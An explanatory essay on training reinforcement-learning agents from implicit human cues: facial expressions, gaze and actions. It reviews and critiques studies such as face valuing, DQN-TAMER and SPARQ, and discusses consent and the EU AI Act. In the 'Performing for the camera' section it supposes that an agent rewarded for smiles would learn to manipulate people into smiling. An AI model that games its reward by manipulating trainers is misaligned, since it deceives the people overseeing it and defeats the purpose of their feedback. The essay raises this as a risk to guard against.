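- *Added signal.* The trainer presses as often as before, and the program also reads her cues. The agent should learn faster or better than from the presses alone, but the trainer saves no work unless she can stop earlier.

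### A face that predicts a button press

With face valuing, Veeriah and colleagues tried to replace some of the user's manual feedback with facial expressions. Their simulated arm picks a grip and then moves ten steps to the object, so a perfect attempt takes 11 steps. If the user presses the disapproval button, the arm has to return to the start, the only place where it can change its grip.

The agent gets information only about the user's face, not about the grip or the object. Software locates 68 points on the face, and the program keeps the 23 on the eyebrows and mouth. It lays four 10-by-10 grids over the possible positions, and each point falls into one cell of each grid. That makes 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 features, of which 92 are active at any moment. The agent uses these features to learn the value of each action with SARSA, the rule that Alonso later used for the thumb gesture.

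As with the thumb, a smile doesn't count as a reward, and the agent learns from the button presses what each expression means. Changing the grip isn't itself penalized, so the agent learned to keep switching grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression.

The test of face valuing involved one well-trained user. With only two grips, an ordinary agent given the grip and the object did better than the face-valuing agent. With more grips and objects, the face-valuing agent needed fewer button presses. The difference was largest with five grips and a new object on every attempt. Over 15 attempts, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with face valuing and 623.6 times without it, a reduction of 78 per cent.

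*Beyond Clever Hans* (Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah, 2017), the first author's later master's thesis, explains, however, that the comparison agent couldn't learn the user's preferences in that test because no object ever came back. The agent needed about 42 presses per object, with only five grips to try. A simple program that tried each grip once and ruled it out after a press would need at most 4 presses per object, or 60 in all. That is less than half of what the face-valuing agent needed, and the program requires no camera.

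The count of presses also leaves out the work the user did with her face. The researchers had asked for clear, repeatable expressions, so her smiles were explicit feedback too. If one grip in five fits and the arm picks at random, she judges five grips per object on average, or 75 over the run. Nobody counted these judgements or measured how demanding they were.

The face-valuing agent never learns which grip fits which object, so the user has to watch every grasp for as long as she uses the arm. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900, had a similar limitation. A psychologist discovered that it tapped its hoof until the questioner's posture and face relaxed. A TAMER agent, by contrast, can eventually work without its trainer. The need for constant watching matters less for a prosthetic arm, because its wearer is always there and may want a different grip each time.

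Five people who had never used the system tried a second version, in which the program condenses the face into a single number, the predicted value, and chooses its actions from that number alone. The face-valuing agents again got through 15 new objects faster than the comparison agents (p = 0.02), so the method doesn't depend on one practised user. But the comparison agents had the same handicap as before, and the thesis reports the time taken in this test, not the number of presses.

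### A camera on top of a programmed reward

An agent that has a reward of its own can use the trainer's face as an added signal. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, give the agent two networks. One estimates *Q*, the total reward to expect from the task, and the other estimates *H*, the trainer's feedback, as in TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

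Both weights start at 1, but the program multiplies α<sub>*h*</sub> by 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps.

Suppose the trainer prefers turning left (*H* is 0.8 for left and −0.4 for right), while the task reward favours turning right (*Q* is 0.2 for left and 0.5 for right). At first the agent turns left, which scores 1.0 against 0.1 for right. If the estimates stay the same, the two scores become equal after about 13,900 steps, when α<sub>*h*</sub> has fallen to 0.25, and from then on the agent turns right. The trainer's feedback therefore guides the agent early on, and mistakes by her or the camera gradually lose their influence.

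Most of the evidence for the method comes from simulated trainers, small programs that gave positive feedback when the agent moved closer to its goal. The feedback came up to two steps late and was sometimes missing. In some runs it ended after 30 episodes. Agents that learned only from feedback then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER agents kept learning from the task reward, which would be useful when human trainers get tired or lose interest.

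In the camera demonstration, a person watched a small robot car find its way through a real maze. A program classified the person's expression as one of eight types and counted happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. About 15 per cent of the readings had the wrong sign. If the errors were equally common for approval and disapproval, 85 per cent accuracy would give about 0.39 bit per reading, well above the best result from the museum.

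Arakawa and colleagues write that the car learned well and refer to a video. They don't give the number of observers, say whether the observers posed their expressions, or report how a car without the camera performed. The last omission is the most serious because the method also learns from the task reward, so the car might have solved the maze without using facial expressions. The demonstration does show that such a system can run in real time.

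### Reading a person who is busy playing

In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed 194 people who played alongside an agent instead of only watching it. Each person played two online games of Space Invaders next to a spaceship controlled by a program. In one game, the program's ship came over early to help. In the other, it came only after destroying all the enemies on its own side. Webcams filmed the players, who had not been asked to be expressive. Afterwards, 116 players preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

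The researchers then tried to predict these preferences. They scored each prediction program by its F1-score, which for each possible answer is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a given answer, *P* is the share of the program's predictions of that answer that were right, and *R* is the share of people who gave that answer whom the program identified. A program that always predicts "late" has a *P* of 0.60 and an *R* of 1 for "late", so it scores 0.75 for that answer and 0 for the other two, an average of 0.25.

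| Type of program | Survey answers only | Survey answers, face, gaze and head movement |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Adding information about the game raised the best score to 0.60. These gains are modest, and some may come from how the researchers picked the scores. Each score is the best of several versions that differed in how the data was prepared. If Candon and colleagues tried every combination they describe, they had 4 versions with survey answers only and 80 that also used camera data. The best of 80 will tend to beat the best of 4 even if the camera data doesn't help.

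All the programs in the comparison also used the surveys, which asked players how much they had liked the helper's behaviour, so the study tested faces as a signal alongside the survey answers. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon remembers the study as predicting preferences from faces, gaze and head position alone, which would be much stronger evidence for replacing explicit feedback.

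She also explains in the interview why she no longer tries to rely on cues alone. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life. A program could easily have interpreted her expression as criticism of the helper. With access to the game, it could discount that expression, but it would need a lot of information about what upsets people in each new task.

In a later study, people played the game next to a small humanoid robot and could press buttons to rate its help, but they gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Reminding them before the robot changed its behaviour led them to give feedback sooner and more often. Reminders worded with "we" rather than "I" didn't produce more feedback, but they made people feel that their feedback was more helpful. Candon points out that too many reminders would annoy people and might make them play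 worse.

*Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes using implicit reactions to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. Stiber and colleagues' robot did this when it paused to ask people whether something had gone wrong.

### Learning from what people do

Some cues don't need a camera pointed at the person's face. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passed ingredients to a person making a pizza. If the person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot can infer that it should pass the cheese first next time. The robot can learn from such actions even though the person isn't reacting to it or trying to teach it.

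The program assumes that people are more likely to take an action the better it suits them:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

*R* is the value of an action to the person, and β is how consistently she chooses the more valuable action. If starting with cheese is worth 1 and starting with sauce is worth 0, she starts with cheese 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, but only 52 per cent when β is 0.1. The program searches for the preferences that make her observed choices, and any button presses, most probable.

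In simulations in which the pair made ten pizzas, the final error in the estimated preferences averaged 0.25 with button presses alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. Some of this difference comes from the setting where β was 0.1, in which the program treated the presses as almost random although they were always correct. Without that setting, the averages are roughly 0.16 for presses alone and 0.09 for both, so adding actions to presses still cuts the error by nearly half.

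However, the simulated people were unusually helpful. They rated every action the robot took without mistakes and chose their own actions by the formula the program assumed. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real users. If it holds up, this kind of cue has a clear advantage over facial expressions, because the person is making the pizza anyway and doesn't have to watch the robot. But the cue is only available when the person takes part in the task, so it can't help someone training a Tetris agent, who makes no moves of her own.

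### Asking less often

A simpler way to reduce the trainer's workload is to ask for less feedback. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help only if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. The agent also waits after each question and stops asking once it has used up its budget.

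They tested it on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube. The last column of the table shows the arm's total reward minus a small penalty for each question.

| When the agent asks | Success | Share of question budget used | Reward after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

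SPARQ succeeded with half as many questions as constant asking, as Muraleedharan and J H claim. But asking at random worked equally well with slightly fewer questions, and SPARQ earned the lowest reward of the three strategies that asked anything. Muraleedharan and J H attribute the success of random asking to the simplicity of the task. The results suggest that about half the questions in constant asking were unnecessary, but they don't show that choosing when to ask helps.

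A program answered the robot's questions in place of a person, and it told the arm what to do next instead of rating what it had done. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much work a trainer would save. A trainer who keeps watching between questions saves only the button presses, and a thumbs up or down was already one of the less demanding inputs that Koppol and colleagues measured. Doing other work between questions may save much more, but the trainer then has to find out what the robot has been doing each time it interrupts.

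An agent that asks for help when it needs it still has an advantage over one that relies on a camera, because the trainer can ignore it between questions. A camera captures useful reactions only while the trainer is paying attention. An experiment could compare the two by giving trainers a second task and measuring how well they do it while the agent either asks questions or reads their faces.

### The work of labelling reactions

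Somebody usually has to label a person's reactions before a program can use them. In face valuing, the user's first button presses provide these labels, and the total of 137.4 includes those presses. Other methods need a separate set of labels, and researchers tend not to count the work of labeling when they describe implicit feedback as requiring no extra effort.

Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied ways for people to supply the labels themselves, varying the order and frequency of labelling. They found that the choice of method could affect how much people felt they had to remember, how difficult they found the labelling and how long it took. Labelling therefore still requires effort, including remembering, which replacing the keyboard was supposed to reduce.

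Labeling reduces a person's total effort only if she uses the system for long enough. If she labels 200 moments and the camera then saves her 50 presses per session, she recovers the effort after four sessions, assuming a label takes as much effort as a press. It takes longer if she has to recall what she felt at each moment, or if she has to add labels when she switches to a different robot.

### People whose faces are hard to read

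Candon and colleagues recruited 360 people for the online game and excluded 166 of them, some because their webcams captured too little usable data. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study, but a product that failed for the same people would leave them unable to give feedback.

Unequal accuracy also causes trouble when two people share a robot. If a program labels approval +1 and disapproval −1, and reads a person correctly with probability *p* and errs at random, the average label for something that person likes is 2*p* − 1. This is 0.8 for an expressive person whom the program reads correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 0.2 for a reserved person whom it reads correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the expressive person likes how the robot stacks the dishes and the reserved person dislikes it, the average over equally many reactions from each is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = +0.3, so the robot follows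 the expressive person's preference. Their ratings would have counted equally if they had used buttons.

Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah argues in a thesis that a program should learn each user's cues separately, because body language differs with people, situations and cultures. This would help with someone who laughs when annoyed, but it can't do much for someone who shows almost no reaction.

### Performing for the camera

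A trainer who knows that a frown will count against the agent may start to monitor her own face, an extra task that she can't stop as easily as she can stop pressing a key. Candon and colleagues avoided asking players to be expressive in a particular way because it can tire people. None of these studies measured whether training in front of a camera is a strain.

As with gestures, her spontaneous expressions may also become deliberate, for example if she smiles at a mediocre move to encourage the agent.

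The agent itself could also manipulate people. If a smile counts as +1, as in the robot car demonstration, an agent that tries to maximize its reward will learn to do whatever makes people smile. People smiled at 60 per cent of the coffee robot's errors in the hallway, so being funny could bring more reward than making coffee. Candon and colleagues expect that limits on social manipulation will become critical as agents get better at understanding people.

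Face valuing is less vulnerable to this because the reward comes only from the button. If the arm makes its user laugh with an absurd grip and then moves forward, she presses the button, and the agent learns that a laugh doesn't mean "go ahead". Being able to correct the agent this way seems a better reason to keep a few explicit signals than the number of presses the camera saves.

### Consent, and the European ban at work

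A person who presses a key chooses to give the program one judgement, while a camera also records her reaction to a phone call and anyone who walks through the room. Candon and colleagues write that designers should respect people's privacy and make sure they know what such agents can do. But informing people can change their expressions. In the museum, visitors moved their mouths more when they believed the agent was learning from their faces, so a system with fully informed users may get fewer spontaneous expressions.

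European Union law may rule out using emotional cues such as facial expressions as feedback from people who train agents as a job. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but none for workers who consent.

The Act's introductory text counts states such as happiness, anger, satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Detecting an obvious expression such as a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the Act's exceptions narrowly and don't extend them to general monitoring of stress or burnout at work.

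A company in the EU would therefore probably break the rule if it filmed its paid labellers to learn which answers pleased or annoyed them. Saving them some keypresses is unlikely to count as a safety reason. The company could argue that its program predicts ratings, not emotions. That argument would be hard to defend if the program first classifies faces as happy or angry, as the one in the robot car demonstration does. It is more plausible if the program predicts keypresses directly from facial movements, although a regulator might reply that it is still inferring satisfaction.

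The prohibition doesn't apply to someone who trains her own robot at home, and the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so experiments like the ones described here could continue. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the prohibition would still allow an employer to use a camera to detect that a labeller is getting tired and offer her a break, though data protection law might restrict the filming.
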